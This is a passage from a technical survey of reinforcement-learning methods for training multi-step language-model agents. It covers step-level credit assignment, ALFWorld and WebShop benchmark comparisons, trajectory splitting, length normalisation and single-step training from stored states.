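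Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that this objective corresponds to a preference model in which the total reward splits into a reward for each step. They do not prove that each step's reward measures how much the action contributed to success. The loss depends only on the totals, so if successful attempts tend to contain a harmless habit, such as a certain way of phrasing the reasoning, the second model can reward that habit.

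The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes iStar's main advantage as not needing an explicit reward model. iStar does need a second language model, which takes up memory much as a critic would, but it works where observations never repeat. In SOTOPIA, a simulation of social conversations, another language model grades from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieved its goal. Liu, Wang and colleagues report improvements of 14% and 48% over GRPO in hard scenarios, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, which are gains of about 2% and 7%.

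### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Most of these methods have results on the same two benchmarks. The table lists success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the standard deviation over three seeds. The HGPO paper's results, including its rerun of GiGPO, use a history of two steps.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 ± 3.1 | 51.5 ± 2.9 |
| GRPO, from the GiGPO paper | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 56.8 ± 3.8 |
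| GRPO, rerun for ProGPO | 75.8 ± 1.0 | 56.8 ± 2.3 |
| GiGPO, original | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 65.0 ± 3.2 |
| GiGPO, rerun for HGPO | 90.2 ± 0.2 | 66.5 ± 1.9 |
| GiGPO, rerun for ProGPO | 85.5 ± 1.3 | 67.6 ± 2.2 |
| HGPO, original | 92.8 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 4.0 |
| HGPO, rerun for ProGPO | 87.8 ± 1.3 | 65.6 ± 2.5 |
| ProGPO | 90.1 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 3.0 |
| T2SPO | 74.7 ± 10.0 | 73.7 ± 3.3 |

GiGPO's advantage over GRPO is the most reliable result here. It is about 10 points or more on ALFWorld and 8 or more on WebShop, and Fan and Liu reproduced it with their own runs of both methods. With a 7-billion-parameter model in the original paper, GiGPO reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and GRPO 77.6%. But with Qwen3-1.7B, Wang, Wu and colleagues measured 71.1% on ALFWorld for both methods, although GiGPO was far ahead on WebShop.

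The ranking of the newer methods is much less certain. ProGPO beats GiGPO by 4.6 points in Fan and Liu's own comparison, but its 90.1% is no better than the 90.2% that He, Feng and colleagues measured for GiGPO. The training set-up can matter more than the estimator. When He, Feng and colleagues let the agent see four earlier steps instead of two, GiGPO rose to 93.3% on ALFWorld and 73.2% on WebShop, higher than HGPO scored with two.

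T2SPO's results are the hardest to interpret. On ALFWorld, it leads GRPO by 1.9 points, which is small given a standard deviation of 10, and trails GiGPO by 12. On WebShop, it has the highest score in the table. However, Zhang, He and colleagues copied all their baseline results, including those for PPO, GRPO and GiGPO, from Feng and colleagues. T2SPO also started with 128 stored attempts from a separate policy that had already trained for 100 updates, which gave it information the baselines lacked.

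Papers in this literature often copy their comparison results from earlier work. The HGPO paper's small-model results for PPO, GRPO and RLOO, a relative of GRPO that leaves the current attempt out of the baseline, are identical to those of Feng and colleagues. The AdaStep paper's WebShop comparison results for the 7-billion-parameter model also match earlier papers. Copying is risky because the same method can score very differently when another team runs it. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured 80.1% for GRPO on WebShop with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 66.1% in the GiGPO paper. This 14-point gap is larger than the difference any method in that paper makes. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' own runs, GiGPO reached 84.1 ± 3.9 and iStar 86.5 ± 2.8, so iStar's lead is within the spread.

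The results for PPO vary even more, which makes it hard to judge critics from these tables. On ALFWorld with the same 7-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 80.4% in the GiGPO paper, ahead of GRPO, but 43.2% in the AdaStep paper. With Qwen3-1.7B, Wang, Li and colleagues report 67.1% on ALFWorld and 34.6% on WebShop, while Wang, Wu and colleagues report 45.6% and 61.1%. All these runs used a critic that works token by token. Wang, Li and colleagues found that CAPO, which places its critic at the step boundaries, consistently outperformed the other methods they tested. But CAPO also changes the importance ratio, so its lead may not come from the critic alone.

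The standard deviations aren't directly comparable either. Zhang, He and colleagues trained each model three times, so their standard deviations include variation between training runs. He, Feng and colleagues varied the seed during testing, which excludes that variation and may explain a standard deviation as small as 0.2. The evaluation also adds noise. With 128 test tasks, as in the T2SPO experiments, a success rate of 75% has a standard error of almost 4 points.

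Both benchmarks also suit methods that compare repeated states. An ALFWorld task has at most 50 steps in a small simulated house, and the tasks come from six categories. A WebShop agent keeps returning to the same results pages. Larger models can solve much of ALFWorld without any of this training. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 scored 96.4% on ALFWorld with prompting alone, but only 23.5% on WebShop. Neither benchmark tests whether comparing matching states would help an agent that repairs software over hundreds of steps, where few observations repeat.

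## Splitting trajectories into separate training examples

The step-level gradient has one term per step, so a training system doesn't have to keep the text of an attempt together. Many systems store each step as a separate training example, made up of the model's context and its response at that step. This lets developers train agents whose contexts change between steps, for instance because old observations disappear. Splitting an attempt leaves the gradient unchanged only if each example contains the right context and gets the right weight.

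### Why systems store steps separately

The older method joins the actions and observations of an attempt into one long sequence and masks the observations. rLLM's *RL Algorithms for Agents*, the documentation of an open-source training library, recommends this for agents whose history only grows and fits into the model's context window. In long tasks the window fills up, and the system has to delete or summarise old material. Reasoning models can lose earlier text much sooner, because many of them discard the reasoning from previous steps. The text the model reads at one step then doesn't continue the text from the step before, so no single sequence contains both contexts. For such cases, the documentation of Swift, another training library, recommends treating each turn as a separate trajectory.

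*Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records every call to the model as an input, an output and a reward. In the paper's example, an agent answers questions with a search tool. The first call turns the user's question into a search query, and the second writes the answer from the question and the retrieved passages. The attempt becomes two training examples. Only the second has a reward of its own, but the system assigns the final return to both for training. The training code doesn't depend on how the agent's software put each input together, so it can train existing agents with almost no changes to their code.

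Separate examples also make it easier to preserve the exact tokens the model sampled. Some systems store the conversation as text and convert it back into tokens for training, but the same text can correspond to different tokens. *Add docs on agent integration and step-wise training* (2026), from the SkyRL library, gives the example of "HAVING", which can be split into "H" and "AVING" or "HAV" and "ING". If the model wrote one version and the training code reads the other, the code computes probabilities for tokens the model never sampled, and the importance ratios become meaningless. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by storing the tokens of each step together with the boundary between context and action. A separate rule builds the next context from these records and can shorten it without changing the stored tokens. One long sequence can also preserve the tokens,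 but only if the history never changes.

The main drawback is that each example repeats tokens from earlier steps. If every step adds 500 tokens to a growing history, a 40-step attempt takes 20,000 tokens as one sequence but 410,000 as 40 separate examples. Limiting each context to 2,000 tokens reduces the total to at most 80,000. In March 2026, SkyRL's developers were working on merging examples when one context continues another.

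Splitting can also change the number of updates, because SkyRL measures mini-batches in examples. Suppose a batch contains 32 attempts with three steps each, and the mini-batch size is 32. The system then makes three updates instead of one, and the second and third use data from an older policy, even if the developer intended to use each batch only once.

### The context behind each action

Let $s_t$ still stand for the full history, and let $c_t = f(s_t)$ be the shortened context that the model reads. The rule $f$ might keep only the last two steps. The probability of a trajectory is then

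$$p_\theta(\tau) = \left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\right] \left[\rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The environment's factors still depend on the full history and still don't contain $\theta$, so the rest of the derivation goes through as before:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\, G_t\right].$$

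Earlier rewards and baselines drop out because the score averages to zero in every context. Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, notes that gradient methods of this type have convergence proofs even in partially observable environments. A shortened context can limit the agent's performance, but the formula still gives the exact gradient for the agent as it runs with that context.

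The training code has to compute each score from the same context the agent had when it acted. Suppose an agent inspects a log with probability 0.5 given its shortened context, but would inspect it with probability 0.9 if it could read the full history. If the training code computes the scores from the full history, they are $+0.1$ for inspecting and $-0.9$ for guessing. The agent took each action half the time, so the average score is $-0.4$ instead of 0. Even if both actions always led to a return of 1, the average update would push the agent towards guessing.

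### Critics that read a shortened context

The argument above applies to methods that use the actual return, such as REINFORCE, but not to *bootstrapping* with a critic that is given only the shortened context. Bootstrapping replaces later rewards with the critic's prediction of them.

Suppose again that the system deletes the first step of the inspect-or-guess task from the context. Both actions then lead to the same context, and the most accurate prediction a critic can make from it is 0.55, the average of 0.8 after inspecting and 0.3 after guessing. At the start, the critic correctly predicts 0.65. Using only the first step's residual ($\lambda = 0$) gives these advantages:

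| First action | Reward | Next prediction | Estimated advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 0 | 0.55 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Guess | 0.2 | 0.55 | +0.10 | −0.15 |

The update trains the agent to guess, and more data wouldn't help because the critic is already as accurate as its input allows. The bias shrinks as $\lambda$ rises and disappears at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline. Another solution is to give the critic the full history, even though the policy doesn't get it, if the history fits in the critic's context window.

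### Summaries that the model writes itself

The rule $f$ adds nothing to the gradient when it deletes text or summarises it with a separate model whose weights are fixed, but summaries written by the model being trained do add to it. *FoldAct* (2025), a paper on training search agents, argues that such summaries violate fundamental assumptions of reinforcement learning because the policy shapes its own future observations.

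The assumptions still hold if one treats each summary as an action. Write $u_j$ for the $j$-th summary and $x_j$ for the text the model read before writing it. Each summary adds a factor $\pi_\theta(u_j \mid x_j)$ to the probability of the trajectory, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\left(\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t) + \sum_j \nabla \log \pi_\theta(u_j \mid x_j)\right)\right].$$

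The policy gradient already accounts for a summary's influence on later contexts, as it does for every other action. The problem arises when the training code treats summaries as observations and leaves out their scores. Suppose a summary mentions the failing test half the time, and the agent succeeds in 80% of attempts with this information and 30% without it. The derivative of the success rate with respect to the logit for mentioning the test is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. Without the summary's score, the estimate is zero, so the agent gets no training signal to mention the test.

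*CompactionRL* (2026) includes the missing terms. When the remaining context budget falls below a threshold, the system adds a fixed instruction to summarise, and the policy writes a summary. The agent then continues from this summary and, by default, the last two turns. Training covers both the summaries and the ordinary actions, which all share the trajectory's reward. The decision to summarise needs no score because it follows a fixed rule. AgentFold, which *ACM* (2026) describes, lets the agent choose when to collapse a stretch of its history into a short record, so the choice is part of the action and its tokens need a score too.

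The same condition applies when one model plays several roles. Luo and colleagues let developers train only the calls of selected roles. This gives the correct gradient if the other roles use a separate model with fixed weights. If all roles share weights, an update also changes the omitted roles, and the gradient doesn't account for the effect of that change.

FoldAct's concern matters more when a system makes several updates on the same data. The new policy would write different summaries, and importance ratios for single steps don't correct for the resulting change in contexts. To limit this shift, FoldAct adds a loss that keeps the policy's behaviour with the summary close to its behaviour with the full history. Summaries can also lengthen attempts. In *ECHO* (2026), summarising the context let search agents work for longer, but it also led to more turns and longer responses.

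### Long attempts produce more examples

If the training code adds up the terms of all steps and divides by the number of attempts, splitting the attempts doesn't change their weights. Many systems instead average over examples or tokens, which gives longer attempts more weight. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attempts by the same model at the same ALFWorld task. One succeeded after 14 steps and 1,663 tokens, and the other failed after 50 steps and 6,446 tokens, so the failure supplies 78.1% of the examples and 79.5% of the tokens.

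The number of examples matters for GRPO's baseline, the average return of the group. If the code attaches the return to every example and averages over examples, long attempts count more often. For attempts with $T_i$ steps and returns $R_i$, the average shifts by

$$\frac{\sum_i T_i R_i}{\sum_i T_i} - \text{mean}_i(R_i) = \frac{\text{Cov}_i(T_i, R_i)}{\text{mean}_i(T_i)}.$$

Suppose one attempt succeeds in one step and another fails in three. The average return is 0.5 over the two attempts but 0.25 over the four examples. The formula gives the same difference of $-0.25$, which is the covariance, $-0.5$, divided by the mean length, 2. The baseline doesn't shift if the attempts are equally long or if their length is uncorrelated with their return.

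SkyRL and rLLM compute the advantage from the last step of each attempt and copy it to the other steps, so each attempt counts once toward the mean. Luo and colleagues split the attempts into calls and compute the statistics over all the calls for a task, which gives longer attempts more influence on the mean.

An attempt's token count can affect its weight when the code combines the examples into one update. If the code averages over all tokens, the failed attempt in the ALFWorld pair gets 79.5% of the total weight before the advantages are applied. In Outcome-Mass Alignment, *Outcome Alignment* counts each attempt once in the mean and standard deviation, and *Mass Alignment* averages the terms within each attempt and then across attempts, so each attempt has the same total weight.

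### Which averages match the derivation

The policy gradient sums over the steps of each attempt and then averages over attempts, so a 50-step attempt contributes 50 terms and a 14-step attempt contributes 14. The agent made more choices in the failed attempt, so that attempt's 79.5% share is not in itself a distortion.

The table compares common averaging rules with this sum. $N$ is the number of attempts, $D_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $L$ is the number of tokens in the step containing a given token.

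| Averaging rule | Weight of one token | Agreement with the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens, divided by a constant $C$ | $1/C$ | Same up to a scale factor |
| Mean over all tokens in the batch | $1/\sum_i D_i$ | Same up to a factor that varies by batch |
| Mean within each step, then over steps | $1/(L\sum_i T_i)$ | Overweights short actions |
| Sum divided by the steps of the attempt | $1/(N T_i)$ | Overweights attempts with few steps |
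| Mean within each attempt, then over attempts | $1/(N D_i)$ | Overweights attempts with few tokens |

Prime Intellect's training system divides the loss by the token count of the whole batch. This divisor is the same for all attempts in the batch, so it only changes the size of the update. It shrinks the update more when a batch happens to contain long attempts, which introduces a slight bias in small batches.

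Dividing by each attempt's own length has a different effect. The log-derivative identity works for any quantity that depends only on the trajectory, including the return divided by the length. For a fixed baseline $b$ and no division by the standard deviation, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(\tau) - b}{D(\tau)} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\right] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(\tau) - b}{D(\tau)}\right].$$

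The update thus follows the gradient of a different objective. Take $b = 0.5$ and, for simplicity, measure length in steps. A success scores about 0.036 after 14 steps but 0.01 after 50, so the agent learns to succeed quickly. A failure scores about $-0.036$ and $-0.01$ at those lengths, so the agent also learns to fail slowly. The baseline now also changes the objective, because it determines how strong these two preferences are.

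A baseline that gives long attempts more weight is much less of a problem, provided the update uses the plain sum over steps. In a large group, this baseline is nearly constant, so its contribution to the gradient averages out to almost zero. In a small group, it depends partly on the attempt's own return and length, which depend on the actions, so some bias remains.

Weighting by length can even reduce noise. The baseline that minimises the variance is an average of the returns weighted by the squared size of each attempt's score. The plain mean is optimal only if the return is uncorrelated with that size, as *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) shows. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, assume that the scores of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. The squared size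 is then proportional to length, and the best baseline is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D R]}{\mathbb{E}[D]}.$$

For attempts whose steps are equally long, this is the average over examples that Outcome Alignment removes. Hao and colleagues found that the length-weighted baseline made little difference to single-answer mathematics, changing first-attempt accuracy on three benchmarks by between $-0.2$ and $+0.5$ points relative to GRPO.

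### Results of Outcome-Mass Alignment

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters using GRPO for 150 updates, with eight attempts per task. The table gives success rates at the end of training, in per cent. The original method averages returns over examples and the update over tokens.

| Benchmark and model size | Runs per method | Original | Outcome only | Mass only | Both |
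|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 1 | 73.4 | 38.3 | 76.6 | 82.8 |
| ALFWorld, 3B | 1 | 74.2 | 61.7 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| ALFWorld, 3B, additional runs | 2 | 70.3 | 66.8 | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 1 | 65.6 | 58.6 | 52.3 | 70.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5B, additional runs | 2 | 47.3 | – | – | 58.2 |
| WebShop, 3B | 1 | 64.8 | – | – | 57.0 |

The full method had a better final result than GRPO in every ALFWorld comparison, and the additional runs with the 3-billion-parameter model make it less likely that this was due to chance. But the drop to 38.3% comes from a single run, and Zhang and colleagues left their additional ALFWorld runs at that model size out of the results. Each evaluation used only 128 tasks, so the increase from 73.4% to 82.8% means 12 more tasks solved.

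WebShop results vary far more between runs. The original method scored 65.6% in the first run and about 47% in both additional runs, although the first evaluation sampled tokens with some randomness and the later ones always chose the most likely token. This gap is larger than the method's effect. In the additional runs, the full method had a higher final score but a slightly lower average success rate during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to attempt lengths in WebShop, where the difference between successes and failures is smaller and sometimes reversed.

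### Why equal weights can still help

Mass Alignment follows a different objective from the expected return, so its success on ALFWorld needs an explanation. One reason is that failures there usually run to the limit of 50 steps, so the agent can't fail much more slowly, although it can write more text per step. Consider the extreme case in which every success has length $D_+$ and every failure has length $D_-$. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the gradient of the length-normalised objective is

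$$\left(\frac{1-b}{D_+} + \frac{b}{D_-}\right) \nabla p.$$

For $b$ between 0 and 1, this points in the same direction as the gradient of the success rate. The averaging rule then changes the size and noise of the updates but not their average direction. When successes differ in length, the rule also favours short ones, which may help an agent that often runs out of steps.

The baseline and the averaging rule also interact. For the pair of attempts with 14 and 50 steps, the average return is 0.5 over attempts and 0.219 over examples. The next table shows each attempt's share of the update multiplied by the difference between its return and the baseline. It assumes steps of equal length and no division by the standard deviation.

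| Method | Success | Failure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.171 | −0.171 | 0 |
| Outcome Alignment only | +0.109 | −0.391 | −0.281 |
| Mass Alignment only | +0.391 | −0.109 | +0.281 |
| Both | +0.250 | −0.250 | 0 |

The original method is already balanced because its low baseline compensates for the failure's many steps. Applying both corrections multiplies both weights by about 1.46, so the direction of the update does not change. With more attempts, the original and corrected updates differ in direction only to the extent that lengths vary among the successes or among the failures.

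Zhang and colleagues' gradient measurements fit this calculation. They computed each method's gradient on several groups of eight attempts, without updating the model. In six ALFWorld groups, the original and fully corrected gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 1.00, where 1 means the same direction, and the corrected gradient was 0.94 to 1.70 times as long as the original. Much of the benefit may therefore come from larger steps and from a different balance between tasks, since the original method gives more weight to tasks with long attempts.

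Outcome Alignment alone raises the baseline but keeps the large weight of the failure, so on average the update lowers the probability of the sampled actions. These downward pushes cancel in expectation if the update uses the plain sum, but they add noise. In a finite update, they also move probability towards actions the agent hasn't tried, including invalid ones. Mass Alignment alone instead raises the probability of the sampled actions on average. When each correction was applied alone, the two gradients pointed in partly opposite directions in five of the six ALFWorld groups.

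Noise alone can't explain the results, because Mass Alignment produced larger gradients than Outcome Alignment but performed better. The direction of the imbalance may matter more. On ALFWorld with the 3-billion-parameter model, Mass Alignment made the policy less random and shortened its attempts earlier than the other methods did. Zhang and colleagues describe these patterns as diagnostic, and no experiment isolates the cause.

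### The debate over length normalisation

For single answers, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed *Dr. GRPO*, which divides by a constant instead of each answer's length and drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the constant divisor to steps, for agents that operate websites from screenshots. A common multi-step form of GRPO divides each attempt's terms by its number of steps $T_i$. In *AsyncWebRL*, failed attempts average 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, so this division would give a step in a failed attempt about 2.4 times less weight than a step in a successful one. *AsyncWebRL* divides by 10 for every attempt instead.

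Under the original rule, responses grew to about 240 tokens per step. With the constant, the agent took fewer steps and used fewer tokens per step, while its reward on test tasks stayed about the same. The length-normalised objective predicts this difference when failed attempts can get longer. Because the constant barely affected the reward, the system's higher overall success rate (45.4%, compared with 42.9% for an earlier system) probably comes from its other changes. Bai and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

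The version with the constant averages returns over attempts and weights attempts in proportion to their length. According to AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, the code also averages the result over all tokens in the batch. This is essentially the combination that Zhang and colleagues call Outcome Alignment only, which lowered success on ALFWorld. Several differences could explain why it did no harm on websites. Failures there are about 2.4 times as long as successes, compared with more than 3.5 times in the ALFWorld pair. Bai and colleagues also limited negative updates when an importance ratio was very large, and they trained larger models. Nobody has compared the two averaging rules on both benchmarks with other settings fixed.

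Developers also disagree about what normalisation should achieve. Bai and colleagues want long failures to count more, while *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trains agents to use desktop software, normalises to keep long attempts from dominating the gradient. The paper tried several normalisation schemes with only a final reward, but concludes that the signal was too sparse. No averaging rule can reinforce actions that the agent doesn't take, and the sampled attempts almost never included successful uses of the harder tools.

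A developer who wants shorter attempts can put a length penalty in the return instead, as Golubev and colleagues did for steps. For an agent that plays Minecraft, He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, define the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\text{success}\} - \lambda_{\text{len}}\, D(\tau)\big],$$

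where $\lambda_{\text{len}}$ is the cost of one token. This penalises long successes and long failures alike, and the plain sum over steps gives its exact gradient once the penalty is part of $R(\tau)$. If a token costs 0.00001, the ALFWorld success with 1,663 tokens has a return of about 0.98 and the failure with 6,446 tokens has a return of about $-0.06$.

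## Training single steps from a fixed set of states

When each step is a separate training example, the steps don't have to come from fresh attempts. In *single-step training*, a developer collects a set of states in advance, has the model write one action from each, and rewards that action immediately without running the rest of the attempt. This saves a lot of time because the model doesn't have to work through a task to reach its later steps. But it changes what the model learns, since the states no longer result from the model's own choices and the reward covers only one step.

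### How ML-Agent learns from stored states

Liu and colleagues' ML-Agent edits and runs machine-learning code, so a full trajectory is slow to produce. They first used an "expert" agent driven by GPT-4o-mini to produce 10,000 trajectories on nine tasks, with a limit of 15 steps and 30 minutes each, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them. They then drew 10,000 states from the same trajectories for reinforcement learning. The model writes one action from each state, the environment executes it, and PPO updates the model with the reward.

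If $\mu$ is the distribution of the stored states, the objective is

$$J_{\text{step}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s, a)\big].$$

The reward is $-1$ for an invalid action or an error, the scaled improvement in the task's metric for a successful edit, and 0 otherwise.

The paper's appendix also uses $J_{\text{step}}$ for the exact sum over the agent's own states, but the two quantities can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose the stored states in the inspect-or-guess task come from an expert who always inspects. The table compares the true expected return with the sum of the two steps' expected rewards in the expert's states.

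| Agent's probability of inspecting | Expected return $J$ | Sum over the expert's states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An agent that always guesses has the lowest return but the highest score on the stored states. Its score of 1.00 adds the 0.2 for guessing to the 0.8 that an agent can expect only after reading the log, and no agent can get both.

### Two changes at once

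The gradient of the single-step objective is

$$\nabla J_{\text{step}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s, a)\big].$$

The single-step gradient differs from the exact policy gradient in two ways. The states come from $\mu$ instead of $d_t$, and the weight on each action is the immediate reward instead of the action value $Q$. Both changes result from fixing the states in the objective. Because $\mu$ does not depend on $\theta$, the gradient lacks the $\nabla d_t$ term, which carries all the credit for an action's effect on later rewards. A developer can choose the states and the weight separately, which gives four combinations. The table shows the gradient for the inspect-or-guess task when the agent inspects half the time.

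| States | Weight on each action | Gradient | What training improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | $Q$ or advantage | +0.075 | The expected return |
| Agent's own | Immediate reward | −0.05 | The reward of each step, in the states the agent reaches |
| Stored | $Q$ or advantage | +0.075 | Long-run decisions, in the states that were stored |
| Stored | Immediate reward | −0.05 | The reward of each step, in the states that were stored |

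The exact gradient of 0.075 is the sum of $-0.05$ from the first step's own reward and $+0.125$ from the changed states at the second step. Freezing the states removes the second term, leaving $-0.05$, so training favours guessing. If the step reward is instead the advantage, $+0.15$ for inspecting and $-0.15$ for guessing, the gradient is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) \times (-0.15) = 0.075$, and training favours inspecting again. The harm in this example therefore comes entirely from using the immediate reward as the weight. ML-Agent uses stored states with immediate rewards. MONA, a safety method, trains an agent in the states it reaches itself but deliberately gives it no credit for later outcomes.

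ML-Agent's reward can create the same problem when an agent should read a file before editing it. Suppose the agent has two steps left, and each edit earns 0.1 if it hasn't read the file and 0.3 if it has. Reading and then editing earns 0.3 in total, while editing twice without reading earns 0.2. But single-step training favours editing immediately, because the first edit earns 0.1 and reading earns 0.

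A poor choice of states can also make the agent worse, even when the advantages are exact. Suppose the policy uses the same parameters in two kinds of state, and an update gains 0.10 in the first kind but loses 0.05 in the second. If the first kind makes up 90% of the stored states, the average change over those states is a gain of 0.085. If it makes up only 10% of the states the agent actually visits, the average change over those is $-0.035$.

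### Reasons for using the expert's states

Liu and colleagues argue that training doesn't need the agent's own states, partly because early in training the model handles the environment's format poorly and so explores few useful states. This would be a good reason for an untrained model, but ML-Agent starts reinforcement learning after imitating 10,000 trajectories in the right format.

They also argue that once the model can use the environment properly, the states it reaches vary only slightly as training updates it. That may be true, but each update also changes the actions only slightly. Suppose an update raises the probability of inspecting from 0.50 to 0.51. The first step's expected reward falls by 0.002. The share of attempts that reach the second step after reading the log rises by one percentage point, but this adds 0.005 to the return. With a terminal reward, actions before the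 last improve the return only through such small shifts. If the agent's states hardly change, that is a reason to store a sample of them, but it doesn't make the expert's states representative.

### Which states the set has to cover

A better argument for using an expert's states is that they include situations the agent would rarely reach by itself. To reach such situations, Kakade and Langford proposed a *restart distribution*, which lets training start from states drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu$. In their corridor example, a random agent that starts at the far end almost never reaches the goal. With a restart distribution, some attempts would start next to the goal and succeed quickly.

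Their guarantee takes a simple form for tasks with $T$ steps and no discounting. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\mu_t$ the stored states for step $t$. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; C \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu_t}\Big[\max_a A^\pi(s, a)\Big], \qquad C = \max_{t,s} \frac{d_t^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu_t(s)}.$$

This follows from the performance-difference lemma, which writes the gap as a sum of the current policy's advantages at the states and actions of the best policy. Replacing those actions with the ones that have the highest advantage cannot decrease the sum. The resulting sum over the best policy's states is at most $C$ times the same sum over the stored states. If no action in the stored states has a positive advantage, the right-hand side is zero and the agent is as good as the best policy.

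The stored states therefore don't have to match the states that the current agent visits, but they must include those that a good policy visits. This is hard when a state is a full history of text. If an expert picks the best action only half the time at each of ten steps, the history that the best policy produces makes up 1 in 1,024 of the stored ten-step histories, so $C$ is at least 1,024. In practice, the model has to generalise from similar histories. The guarantee also requires the current policy's advantages, which depend on everything that happens after the action.

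Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues (2003) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Policy Search by Dynamic Programming*. It trains a separate policy for each step, starting with the last, where only the immediate reward counts. For the step before, it samples an action from a stored state and then runs the trained last-step policy. It continues backwards to the first step. In the inspect-or-guess task, the algorithm first trains the second-step policy on states that follow inspecting and states that follow guessing. At the first step, it then compares total returns of 0.8 for inspecting and 0.5 for guessing, and chooses to inspect.

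If the stored states have the same distribution as the states a comparison policy visits, and the policy for each step is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available choice on them, then the combined policy's expected return over $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$ below the comparison policy's. Each training problem is a single decision, as in ML-Agent, but the reward is the return from that step to the end of the task. A language-model agent usually uses the same parameters for every step, so training an early step can also change the policy at later steps, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

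Mistakes take an agent to states the expert did not visit, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an agent departs from the expert with probability 0.01 at each of 20 steps and never recovers. A mistake at the first step spoils 20 steps, one at the second spoils 19, and so on, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most $0.01 \times (20 + 19 + \dots + 1) = 2.1$. If the agent always recovered at the next step, the expected number would be 0.2. An agent trained only on an expert's successful trajectories gets little practice in recovering.

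The most restricted fixed set contains only the starting states. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer mathematics questions in one turn, then told them to try again after each wrong answer. The single-turn training included no histories that contained a failed answer, and in about 70% of the cases where a model failed five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time. With a 3-billion-parameter model, training over five turns raised the share of problems solved within five attempts from 79.7% to 88.5%.

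### Long-run weights on stored states

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, keep the expert's states but estimate the final score each action leads to. Their agent starts from states along successful GPT-4 trajectories and writes its own action. A frozen copy of the agent then finishes the task five times after the agent's action and five times after the expert's. Each action's step reward is its average final score, which estimates $Q$ for the frozen copy. If the agent's action has a lower step reward than the expert's by more than a threshold, and the agent's attempt also ends with a lower final score, training raises the probability of the expert's continuation relative to the agent's.

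On the household tasks in ALFWorld, where each attempt succeeds or fails, the threshold is 0.5, so with five continuations per action, the expert's action needs at least three more successes than the agent's. This filters out many differences that are due to chance. With Llama-2-7B, the average score over shopping, database and household tasks was 69.4, compared with 60.6 after imitation alone and 66.4 for a method that compares only whole trajectories. However, the extra attempts mean that each comparison takes a lot of compute, and an action that helps the frozen copy may not help the improved agent.

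A learned critic can replace these extra attempts. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) trains models of $Q$ and $V$ on stored transitions (state, action, reward and next state). The policy then learns to imitate the stored actions, with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated advantage. This training needs no further interaction with the environment, but any systematic error in the critic carries over to the policy. *SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a student model write its own responses to recorded histories and learn from a teacher model, using relative step advantages to stabilise training. Each training step ran at least 4.7 times faster than a step of the same kind of distillation in a live environment.

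### When the immediate reward is enough

The immediate reward gives the correct gradient at a state if the expected return after the current step is the same for every action. Then $Q(s,a) - r(s,a)$ depends only on the state, so, like a baseline, it doesn't change the expected gradient. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) argues that this roughly holds for programming tasks where a model submits a program, sees one failed test and tries again. The reward for each attempt is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. If an ideal programmer can write a correct program on the next attempt whatever came before, a bad attempt lowers the reward for that attempt but not for later ones.

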